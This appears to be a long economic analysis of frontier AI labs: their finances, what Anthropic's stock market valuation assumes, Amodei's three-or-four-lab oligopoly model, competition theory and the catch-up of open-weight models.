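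The Chinese financial site 金融界 notes in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) that this adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, about 24 times Anthropic's operating loss, which is probably how Pejic arrived at that ratio. The ratio isn't very informative because Anthropic's loss is so close to zero. Per dollar of revenue, OpenAI lost about $1.35 and Anthropic about 3 cents.

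Run rates, which scale recent revenue to a full year, are a less reliable guide. In October, OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Its actual third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year.

OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any listing until 2027. Pejic thinks public investors would value it much lower, which would leave it short of money in a contest that demands huge spending. But OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue. It seems early to rule the company out, because one growing this fast can still recover if investors keep covering its losses.

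In the best-known measure of the business market, Anthropic has 55 per cent of spending on API access and OpenAI has 31 per cent, but the measure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The accounts allow a rough check. If usage-based business customers still supplied 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, they paid it about $13.6 billion. OpenAI's business revenue was somewhat over $5 billion. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would then be larger than Menlo's figures imply. The comparison includes sales that Menlo doesn't count, such as subscriptions, and leaves out every other supplier, so it supports Menlo's ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI but not the 55 per cent share.

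Google can pay for new models out of its other businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside investors. Google also gains from Anthropic's success, both as a shareholder and as the supplier to which Anthropic has guaranteed the largest minimum payments. If Gemini lost customers to Claude, Google would get some of the money back as rent for its computers.

### What a value of $1.5 trillion assumes

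Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including those its banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). The sale brought in about $93.5 billion and was the largest stock market listing on record. The buyers got a claim on profits but little control, because a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

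Reports differ on what this made the whole company worth. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion, which at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion at $97 a share, which implies about 13.4 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. Pejic reports that the price rose from about $82 in late November to more than $110 on 1 December, which on the larger count added half a trillion dollars to Anthropic's value in about a week.

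A company's value depends on the profits investors expect from it. If next year's profit then grows at a steady rate forever, a standard formula gives the value:

*value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)*

The required return is the normal return on investments of similar risk. If it is 8 per cent and profits do not grow, a value of $1.5 trillion requires a profit of $120 billion a year. If profits grow by 3 per cent a year forever, a profit of $75 billion next year is enough. Anthropic's adjusted operating income in the third quarter comes to about $10 billion when annualised, before deducting tax and share-based pay.

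Investors clearly don't expect a profit of $120 billion next year, and the later Anthropic's profits start, the larger they must be to justify its value. If Anthropic earned nothing for five years and then a constant profit forever, that profit would have to be $176 billion a year, or $259 billion if it earned nothing for ten years.

These profits would require very large sales. In June, when Anthropic was worth $965 billion, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that the company would need revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent, to justify that value. At the same ratio, a value of $1.5 trillion would require revenue of about $540 to $700 billion. That is at least three times the $177 billion a year that Menlo Ventures estimates businesses now spend on generative AI from all suppliers.

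Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2 per cent of the benefit they create offers another way to judge the $120 billion. By October, investors had put about $141 billion into Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's count, and the company raised about $92 billion more by selling shares in its listing. A normal return of 8 per cent on that money is about $19 billion a year, so the other $101 billion or so would be economic rent. At Nordhaus's rate, a rent of that size requires $4.6 trillion of benefit a year, about 4 per cent of world output, even if Anthropic kept the innovators' entire share. Benefits that large are possible with transformative AI but hard to imagine without it.

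People who bought at $83 would earn only 8 per cent, because the price already includes the expected rent. Most of the gain from that rent has gone to founders, employees and earlier investors. New shareholders will earn more than 8 per cent only if Anthropic does better than the price assumes. If it does worse, they could do badly, as Cisco's shareholders did.

So far this treats the future as certain. If investors give Anthropic a 30 per cent chance of becoming dominant and think the company is worthless otherwise, then

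*$1.5 trillion = 0.3 × value if dominant*

If Anthropic has a 30 per cent chance of becoming dominant and would otherwise be worth nothing, its $1.5 trillion market value implies that it would be worth $5 trillion if dominant. At a discount rate of 8 per cent and with no growth, that means $400 billion of profit a year. If the company would still be worth $500 billion without dominance, the implied value if dominant falls to about $3.8 trillion. If the chance of dominance is 10 per cent and the company would otherwise be worth nothing, the implied value rises to $15 trillion, or $1.2 trillion of profit a year. The share price is the same in every case, so whether investors expect a likely, ordinary success or an unlikely, gigantic one can't be inferred from the price.

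### Why transformative AI could lower the value of later profits

The 8 per cent return may not hold if AI transforms the economy. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates, whether people think it will go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save. In either case, borrowers have to offer more to attract money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use inflation-linked bonds and growth forecasts from many countries to show that higher expected growth leads to higher long-term real rates (rates after inflation).

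Economists often write the relation between growth and interest like this:

*real interest rate = impatience + aversion to uneven spending × growth in spending*

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending in the future, even if they will be no richer later. Aversion to uneven spending measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent, an aversion of 1 and growth of 2 per cent a year, the real interest rate is 3 per cent. If growth rises to 15 per cent, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the rate is 16 per cent.

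Higher discount rates greatly reduce the present value of distant profits. A profit of $400 billion in ten years is worth about $185 billion today at 8 per cent, but $91 billion at 16 per cent. A steady profit of $120 billion a year is worth $1.5 trillion at 8 per cent and $750 billion at 16 per cent.

Faster growth can also raise the lab's own profits, which increases its value. If its profits grow exactly as fast as the economy, and aversion to uneven spending is 1, the two effects cancel out. This is because the valuation formula depends on the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate, which is 1 percentage point in both examples. With an aversion of 2, the gap widens from 3 points to 16, and the same starting profit is worth less than a fifth as much. In that case, the lab's profits would have to make a large jump or outgrow the economy to keep the company's value steady.

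Some investors might accept a lower return from a lab than from other companies. A worker who fears losing a job to AI could hold Anthropic shares as insurance, since the shares would probably pay off if AI did replace workers. But this works only if Anthropic beats its rivals and its shareholders get to keep the profits.

The accounts don't contain enough evidence to answer these questions, because they cover only a few quarters in which people still did most of the world's work. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at 47 per cent a quarter, it would exceed today's world output in under five years, so growth has to slow, but the filings don't show when. The price ceiling depends on Claude's lead over its best rival, and the $600 million of price cuts is only indirect evidence about that lead. Past costs also don't show what training will cost if AI takes over more of the work of building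 AI, as Anthropic plans.

Anthropic's long-term computing contracts could help or hurt it. If better chips and AI-designed data centres make computing very cheap, a lab that has fixed its prices into the 2030s will pay far more than a newcomer. But if AI does most of the world's work and every firm wants more computing than it can get, the contracts could be among Anthropic's most valuable assets.

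## Dario Amodei's model of a market with three or four labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects three or perhaps four labs to share the AI market and earn profits that are neither enormous nor zero. Economists call a market with a few large sellers an oligopoly. Amodei explained his reasoning in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, using deliberately simple numbers that don't describe Anthropic.

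### How a lab can profit from every model and still lose money

Amodei's first example is a lab that pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half to train new models and half to serve customers. The customers pay $150 billion, so its profit is $50 billion.

The lab's gross margin is 67 per cent, because serving customers costs $50 billion of the $150 billion they pay. Training takes 50 per cent of the computing. These two percentages determine the profit:

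*profit = computing bill × (gross margin − training share) ÷ (1 − gross margin)*

A lab therefore makes money as long as its gross margin is higher than the share of its computing that goes to training. Amodei expects this to hold for the industry. Every lab ends up dividing its computing between training and serving customers, because a lab that trained nothing would soon fall behind and lose its customers, and a lab that served nobody couldn't raise money for next year's computing. Amodei also argues that training has logarithmic returns, so each further improvement requires multiplying the budget. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by only 1.4, and the lab might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or on engineers.

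Labs must order computing a year or two before they use it. After the lab has ordered its $100 billion of computing, demand at the same prices may turn out higher or lower than it expected.

| Computing that customers use | Revenue | Computing left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
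| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

Amodei concludes that labs profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it. A very profitable year could therefore leave a lab with a weaker next model, because customers used the computing power that its researchers needed.

The example leaves out salaries and other costs, which are large in practice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, more than the $1.50 in the example, but still made a small operating loss.

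Ordering too much computing is more dangerous for a lab than ordering too little. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of computing to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. A careful lab therefore orders less than it might need and accepts that it may have to turn customers away. A lab that is short of computing also has little reason to undercut its rivals' prices.

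Patel asked why the leading labs were losing money if the business was sound, and Amodei answered with a second example. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion in revenue and costs $1 billion to run, so over its life it makes a $2 billion profit. But in that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so the lab loses $7 billion that year.

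Such a company's profit depends on how fast its training costs grow. Each model brings in $3 after running costs for every $1 of training, so the lab breaks even if training costs triple every year. If they stay flat, it makes $2 billion a year. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing for frontier AI systems grew by a factor of 3.09 a year over 15 years, which is very close to the break-even rate.

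Amodei estimates that the industry is building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that this will roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 total would cost $3 to $4.5 trillion a year. Growth at that rate can't last, because three more years of tripling would bring the cost to between $81 and $121 trillion, about as much as the world economy now produces. Training costs have to level off well before then, and Amodei expects the labs to become steadily profitable when they do. This assumes that their margins on each model hold up in the meantime.

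### The comparison with cloud computing

According to Amodei, monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, where each new user makes the product more useful to the others. He says AI has few network effects but a very high cost of entry, which tends to limit a market to a few firms. His example is cloud computing, which has three or four large providers. An investor with $100 billion who wanted to compete with them would also have to match skills they have built up over years, and the added competition would lower the margins that attracted the investor.

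The cloud market looks the way Amodei describes. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that three companies had 74 per cent of it in 2023. But the OECD also lists switching costs among the features of cloud computing. Moving a company's data and software to another provider is slow and expensive, whereas switching AI models is often easy. Amodei thinks the labs are protected instead by the differences between their models, which are greater than those between cloud services. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of coding, so some customers will pay more for the one that suits them.

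The evidence is ambiguous about how much the models differ. Korinek and Vipra report that in November 2024 users who compared answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the first about 55 per cent of the time, and they conclude that the leading models are close substitutes. But the average could also be 55 per cent if the first model won 90 per cent of comparisons on half of all tasks and 20 per cent on the other half. The models would then be very different, and each lab could charge more for the work its model does best.

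Entry has also been easier than the cloud comparison suggests. The number of developers whose models offer the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, according to the OECD. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Neither fact quite refutes Amodei. The OECD's count includes cheap models well below the best in quality, and SpaceX has since fallen well behind the leaders, which suggests that reaching the frontier is easier than staying there.

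### What a few competing firms earn

Amodei named Cournot competition as the economics behind this model. Each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the whole amount. Suppose the demand for AI work is

*P = 100 − Q*

where P is the price and Q is the total amount that all labs supply. Each unit costs 20 to produce. A single lab that supplies q units earns q × (100 − q − 20), which is highest when q is 40. The price is then 60 and the profit is 1,600.

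When there are two labs, each one's best choice depends on the other's. A lab earns most by supplying half of what remains after subtracting its rival's supply from 80. If the rival supplies 40, the lab's best reply is 20. The rival's best reply to 20 is 30, the lab's best reply to 30 is 25, and so on until both supply 26.7 and neither wants to change. With n labs, the same reasoning gives

*supply of each lab = 80 ÷ (n + 1)*

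*profit of each lab = (80 ÷ (n + 1))²*

The last column of the table assumes that each lab also has to spend 300 on training.

| Number of labs | Price | Profit of each lab | Profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 711 | 411 |
| 3 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| 4 | 36 | 256 | −44 |

Three labs can operate profitably in this market. If a fourth joined, all four would lose money, so it stays out, and the other three keep their profits without any agreement. But these profits may be small, because the three labs also have to pay the high entry costs that keep rivals away. Any training cost between 256 and 400 leaves room for exactly three labs, and each of them keeps between 0 and 144.

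Bertrand competition gives a very different result, because firms set prices instead of quantities. Suppose two labs sell identical work at 46.7. Either one could charge 46 and take every customer, so the other would have to cut its price too, and this would continue until the price reached 20. Neither lab could then pay for its training. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, points out that a market like this can support only one firm when entry is costly. A second firm that foresees the price war won't enter, so the first can charge the monopoly price.

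In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was "close to Bertrand competition", because many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Prices have kept falling since. The OECD finds that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

Falling prices don't prove a price war, because costs have fallen too. If the unit cost drops from 20 to 10 in the three-lab example, the price drops from 40 to 32.5, but each lab's profit rises from 400 to 506. Amodei told Patel that gross margins were "very positive", and Anthropic's revenue in 2026 is well above its whole computing bill, including research. This looks more like Cournot competition than Bertrand, at least for the leading lab.

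Amodei also said that profits don't fall to zero when three firms all act rationally and independently. That isn't true in general, because in Bertrand's model two firms are enough to eliminate profit. Amodei's conclusion requires something that weakens price competition, which could be differences between the labs' AI models or the need to buy computing in advance.

### Why buying computing early can keep prices up

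*Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) showed that firms can compete on price, as in Bertrand's model, and still earn Cournot profits. In the paper's model, two firms first decide how much capacity to build. They then see each other's capacity and set their prices. Customers go to the cheaper firm first, but it can't serve more of them than its capacity allows.

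In the running example, suppose capacity costs 20 a unit and production costs nothing after that. Both labs build 26.7 units, the Cournot amount, and charge 46.7, the price at which they sell out. A lab that cut its price to 45 would gain nothing, because it would have no capacity to serve extra customers. A lab that raised its price would lose more from the drop in sales than it gained on each remaining sale. Neither lab wants to build more capacity, because that would push the price down.

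The labs earn less if both overbuild. The profits below follow from Kreps and Scheinkman's formulas, and the figures for 40 and 50 units are averages.

| Capacity of each lab | What happens to prices | Profit of each lab |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7 | Both charge 46.7 and sell out | 711 |
| 33.3 | Both charge 33.3 and sell out | 444 |
| 40 | Prices keep changing as the labs undercut each other | 100 |
| 50 | Prices keep changing, at a lower level | −375 |
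| 100 | The price falls to zero | −2,000 |

The market for AI resembles this model in several ways. Labs sign contracts for computing capacity long before they know what they will charge, and that capacity limits how many customers they can serve. They also know a fair amount about one another's plans. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, lists its largest computing contracts. The result doesn't require exactly two firms or identical products. *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield Cournot outcomes* derives it for any number of firms in a slightly different game, and Yin and Ng (1997), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, find a similar result for two firms whose products differ.

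Labs can use spare computing for research, which gives them another reason not to cut prices that the firms in Kreps and Scheinkman's model lack. A factory owner earns nothing from spare capacity and so will accept almost any price for its use, but a lab has no reason to sell computing for less than the research is worth.

In other ways, labs are less committed than the firms in the model. Anthropic rented $5 billion of extra computing on short contracts in a single quarter, so capacity isn't completely fixed. The amount of work a chip can do also keeps growing. Suppose both labs have built 26.7 units of capacity and a better algorithm doubles what their chips can produce. Each now has 53.3 units to sell, and if demand hasn't changed, its average profit drops from 711 to 11. Demand for AI has been growing very quickly, which has probably prevented this so far. If that growth slowed while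 chips kept getting more productive, the labs could fall into a price war even though none of them had ordered too much computing.

Kreps and Scheinkman warned against taking their model as a description of any real industry. They wrote that whether Cournot or Bertrand was right is "an empirical question" whose answer depends on what firms decide first and what they know when they decide it.

### Patel's objection

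Patel mainly objected that a lab can charge a high price only while its model is better than the alternatives, which follows from the price ceiling. If a lab stopped training new models, Patel said, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin. Patel concluded that Amodei's model of the market never reaches a steady state, because the labs have to keep making progress forever.

Amodei disagreed, citing the comparison to cloud computing. That comparison addresses only part of the objection, because high entry costs protect the leading labs from newcomers but not from each other.

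A better reply is that the labs' finances can be steady while the technology keeps changing. If each lab spends the same amount on research every year and they all improve at the same pace, research is a recurring cost, like the 300 for training in the Cournot example. The labs make a profit as long as this cost is smaller than the margin they earn by keeping up.

Even then, customers have to keep caring about the improvements, and chatbot users may have stopped. Amodei said chatbots have reached the point where a smarter model "doesn't really help the average consumer that much". If the same happened in coding and office work, a lab could keep its technical lead and still lose its pricing power.

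Leads have been short. Patel observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep changing places "every few months", and the OECD finds that developers usually stay at its price-quality frontier for only a few months. Amodei expects leads to last longer once AI speeds up a lab's own research, but whether this could put one lab permanently ahead is a separate dispute.

### How research can use up the profits

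In the Cournot example, a bigger market has room for more labs. If there were four times as many customers and training still cost 300, the market could support eight labs. Sheldon derives a simple rule for a slightly different demand curve:

*number of firms = √(total spending by customers ÷ cost of entry)*

If customers spend $900 billion a year and each lab has to spend $100 billion to compete, the market has room for three labs. If customer spending grows to $1.6 trillion, it has room for four.

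The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that this rule fails when firms can win customers by spending more on quality. In his account, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and a larger market gives them a reason to spend more. These costs are sunk, meaning a firm can't recover them if it leaves the market.

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, work through a version of the theory. While the market is small, growth brings in new firms. Past a certain size, the existing firms start trying to outspend each other on quality, and the number of firms slowly falls as the market grows. In their example, the market has room for about 3.1 firms at this turning point, but only 2.6 if it is infinitely large. If firms didn't compete on quality, a market 100 times its size at the turning point would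 have room for about 31.

This supports Amodei's prediction that there will be three or four labs even if AI becomes a large part of the economy, but it is much less encouraging about their profits. In Sutton's theory, firms keep entering or raising their spending until profits fall to a normal return, and customers get the benefit. In Ford and Stern's example, prices rise as the number of firms falls, but quality rises faster, so customers still get more for their money. AI could therefore end up with three labs that have high gross margins and no new rivals but earn only a normal return.

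Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink markets in six countries. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) later found support for most of the theory's predictions, including that markets where firms compete through research or advertising tend to stay more concentrated as they grow. Bakker's *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* describes a similar pattern in film, where costs escalated while the American market was growing quickly, and eight companies then dominated international production and distribution.

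*Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found instead that products with higher sunk costs relative to running costs had more producers, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This is probably because firms that have already paid for a plant keep using it even when returns are poor. Labs with computing contracts they can't cancel might do the same, so a fourth or fifth lab could stay in the market and hold down everyone's prices long after it had any hope of earning back its investment.

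A Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how much of the profit a research race could consume. Several rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A lab that spends x while its rivals spend y can expect to gain

*prize × x ÷ (x + y) − x*

Each lab raises its spending until another dollar brings in just one dollar of expected prize. With n equal rivals, this gives

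*total spending = prize × (n − 1) ÷ n*

Two labs together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two thirds, and four spend three quarters. If the prize is $900 billion, three labs spend $200 billion each and gain $100 billion each on average. The winner makes a net $700 billion, and the others lose $200 billion each.

The same formula applies if the labs share the prize in proportion to their spending instead of one lab winning all of it. In Amodei's first example, a lab has $100 billion left after serving its customers and spends $50 billion of it on training. If three such labs competed for their combined $300 billion in this way, each would spend about $67 billion on training and keep $33 billion. They would still be profitable, but each would earn about a third less than Amodei assumed.

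The result depends heavily on how much extra spending helps. If returns diminish so that a lab has to spend four times as much to double its weight in the contest, three labs spend only a third of the prize's value in total. They spend all of it, on average, if the biggest spender always wins.

Amodei and Patel disagreed about how much a lab gains by spending more on computing. Amodei doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would be much better than spending $300 billion, because returns diminish. Patel replied that it would be if a competitor were spending $1 trillion. With diminishing returns, the larger budget produces only a slightly better model, but that small lead could be worth a great deal if most customers choose the best model available. The labs' future profits depend more on how readily customers switch for a small improvement than on how many labs there are.

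### Korinek and Vipra's case for a more concentrated market

The economist Anton Korinek and the researcher Jai Vipra think the market could become much more concentrated than Amodei expects, but their own paper shows how quickly things can change. When they circulated the first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4.

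Korinek and Vipra's case starts with the high fixed cost of training, which favours labs with many customers. One model can also do many kinds of work, from editing text to checking code, so a general lab can spread its training costs over far more products than a specialist can. As training costs rise, fewer labs can cover them in a market of a given size, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether it will grow faster than training costs.

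Under Sheldon's rule, if there is room for four labs today and both the market and the cost of competing triple every year, there will still be room for four. If the market only doubles each year while the cost triples, there will be room for about two after three years and only one after five.

User behavior could add to the leader's advantage. AI models can improve with use, as Google's search engine did, although Korinek and Vipra note that user data isn't the main source of the models' progress. Many people also keep using the product they started with.

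Korinek and Vipra worry that these forces could tip the market towards one or a few firms, as happened with many digital platforms. In those markets, a first mover attracted many imitators, they all lost money for years, and most gave up. The survivors then earned the monopoly profits their investors had hoped for. On this view, the labs are accepting losses for a chance at monopoly. Amodei instead attributes the losses to training costs that are growing temporarily fast. Both explanations fit the labs' current accounts, and we can't tell which is right until growth slows. Amodei expects several labs to become profitable at that point, while a tipping market would have one or two profitable labs and several failures.

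A company that operates in several layers of the industry, such as Google or Microsoft, could also refuse to supply rival labs, charge them more, or make its own model the default in its office software.

Owning several layers can also lower prices. Suppose one company controls the computing in the earlier example and another controls the only model. Each unit costs the computing company 20, and it earns the most by charging the lab 60. The lab then charges its customers 80, and the two companies together earn 1,200. A single company that owned both would charge customers 60 and earn 1,600. An integrated company like Google could therefore undercut a lab that rents its computing and still make more money, without doing anything unfair.

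Korinek and Vipra discuss several remedies, most of which would reduce the leading lab's profits:

- Shared or public training data would make it easier for other labs to catch up, although sharing data can conflict with privacy law.
- Common technical standards, and services that offer several models for one fee, would make switching easier.
- Requiring labs to share research results would reduce a technical lead.
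- Competition authorities could block mergers and examine exclusive deals between labs and cloud companies.
- Rules like those for public utilities could require a lab to charge similar customers the same price.

Some of these could make AI more dangerous. Stronger competition may push labs to spend less on safety, and publishing a capable model or the research behind it gives access to people who would misuse it. Korinek and Vipra accept that governments may at some point have to give up some competition for safety. Less competition would protect the leading labs' profits, unless governments also limited their prices.

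### Where Gans expects market power to arise

In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans looks for market power mainly in data. He divides the industry into markets for training data, input data and AI predictions. For a system that makes diagnoses, for example, a hospital's past records are training data, a new patient's test results are input data, and the diagnosis is the prediction. According to Korinek and Vipra's summary, Gans argues that training data mostly affects whether a firm can enter a market, while input data affects the cost and quality of what it sells there.

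Gans concludes that much depends on whether firms can buy and sell data. If hospitals sell their records to any lab that will pay, no lab gets a lasting advantage from them. If one lab buys exclusive rights to the records, it could monopolize diagnosis while facing strong competition in everything else. A market with three or four general labs could therefore contain many smaller monopolies, some of which might belong to hospitals or software firms instead of labs.

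Having the most data doesn't guarantee dominance, however. Gans shows that a lagging firm can catch up if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. If a system gets 80 per cent of cases right after learning from 10,000 patients, 90 per cent after 100,000 and 91 per cent after a million, a firm with data on 100,000 patients is only one percentage point behind a leader with data on a million.

The way an AI system reaches customers can matter as much as its quality. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a plain-language summary that Gans had Claude write, describes how an established company can keep its customers with a worse AI system if that system is part of a platform they already depend on. This favours Google and Microsoft over labs that mainly sell model access.

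### How to tell an oligopoly from a monopoly

How long the best model stays ahead is a better sign of whether AI is becoming a monopoly than market share alone. A lab with 55 per cent of the market could be one of three strong competitors or on its way to 90 per cent. Leads of a few months, like those the OECD finds, fit an oligopoly. Amodei's model would no longer apply if one lab stayed clearly ahead through several generations of models and its lead kept growing.

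The leading lab's prices are another sign of whether it has serious competitors. In an oligopoly, they should fall when a rival releases a comparable model. A monopolist has no such rival and can charge almost as much as its customers would otherwise pay human workers. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models this case and finds that an AI monopolist typically charges both for access and for use, and sets its fees as high as the wages available to displaced workers allow. Competing labs could also charge both ways, so prices close to the cost of human labour would be much stronger evidence of monopoly. Outside coding, businesses pay Anthropic less than $900 a year per user on average, far below any office worker's salary, and in the third quarter Anthropic gave up about $600 million of revenue through lower prices and discounts. Both suggest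 that it still faces real competition.

The number of labs that can pay for the next model also matters. If the cost of competing keeps growing faster than the market, the number of labs will fall even without anticompetitive conduct. For example, if investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, the market could be left with two leading labs without either having made a better model.

None of this would show whether the remaining labs are making much money, which depends on how far their gross profits exceed their research spending. If three labs keep high gross margins while their research budgets level off, as Amodei predicts, they could earn large profits for a long time. If research spending instead rises whenever gross profits do, there could still be only three labs, but most of the gain would go to their customers and computing suppliers.

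## Open-weight models and the argument that prices fall to cost

Amodei's prediction of steady profits depends on the labs' models staying different from one another. A more pessimistic argument is that very capable AI will make the models nearly identical, leaving the labs with little profit just as their technology becomes most useful. Open-weight models are an early test of this argument because they now match the best closed models within months and cost much less to use.

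### How equal AI could eliminate the labs' profits

The argument starts from what the labs have in common. They get their chips from the same few suppliers and train largely on the same public text, so most of the difference between their models comes from software and training methods.

The next premise is that AI will take over the work of improving those methods. A capable system could write more efficient code, find better statistical techniques and design better training runs, and each improvement would help it find the next. There are probably several near-best ways to train a model on the same hardware and data, and any lab whose AI can improve itself should eventually find one of them, whatever methods it started with.

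The labs' products would then be much the same. Specialising wouldn't help for long, because a rival's AI could build the same specialised model. Customers would choose on price, and the labs would undercut each other until the price covered only the cost of running a data centre. With two equally good office agents, as in the earlier example, a customer would keep $96,000 of the $100,000 the work is worth, and neither lab could recover its training costs.

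The argument allows some exceptions. A lab that reached transformative AI first could charge monopoly prices until the others caught up, or use its lead to gain lasting power. Labs could also profit from private data about how customers use their products. Bloomberg earns high margins by selling financial data to hedge funds that compete fiercely, and a lab might sell its data to other labs in the same way.

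Two steps in the argument hold only under certain assumptions about computing power. The same training methods produce equally good models only if the labs have equal computing power, and a lab with three times as much would probably still be ahead. Even if the labs' products are identical, prices fall to cost in Kreps and Scheinkman's model only if the labs have enough spare computing power to take each other's customers.

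### Amodei's concession

Amodei raised a similar possibility in the interview with Patel. If AI models can produce other AI models, he said, that ability could spread through the whole economy until there was "no moat around anything at all". He saw this as a reason to expect every industry, including AI, to become a commodity business. He placed this long after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

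Patel suggested that AI would be hit harder than other industries because AI research is unusually dependent on raw intelligence, which would be abundant, and because new AI methods spread faster than most technologies. Amodei replied that some parts of AI research move slowly, and that the rest of the economy would speed up to the same pace once AI was building AI.

Patel's version seems more plausible. Ports, copper mines and drug patents would still be scarce if everyone had brilliant AI researchers. Computing power would be scarce too, so free knowledge wouldn't be enough to train a frontier model. The labs would lose the advantage of having better ideas, and whoever owned the most computing power would gain.

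### DeepSeek in January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek, the research lab of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. R1 was roughly as good as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released about four months earlier. According to the newsletter Memorandum, R1 costs about $0.55 per million input tokens (the text a user sends), while comparable OpenAI models cost more than $15.

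DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million. Part of the saving came from using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* compares the $6 million with the $5 to $10 billion that Amodei had expected a frontier training run to cost by 2025 or 2026, and concludes that high training costs had never really protected the labs.

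That comparison exaggerates the saving. In April 2024, Amodei said training a frontier model cost about $100 million, which is a fairer benchmark because DeepSeek's model matched one from 2024. DeepSeek's figure also covered only the final training run of R1's base model, not the earlier research and failed experiments. Even so, DeepSeek showed that a follower could quickly match a new kind of model for much less money.

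On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent because investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that on the same day, the venture capital firm Lightspeed sent Anthropic the first $1 billion of a $3.5 billion investment.

Lightspeed's bet held up better than the fear about chips. Anthropic's revenue run rate reached about $3 billion by May 2025 and $9 billion by the end of 2025. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that analysts expected the four largest cloud companies to invest about $665 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres.

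R1 may not have been good enough at the work customers were paying for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. This makes 2026 a much better test of the argument than the DeepSeek episode.

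### How far behind open models are

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on a popular index of AI capability and found that open models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

On the predicted day, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on a related index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

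Other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses data on the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

| What is measured | How far open models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
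| Length of task an agent can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
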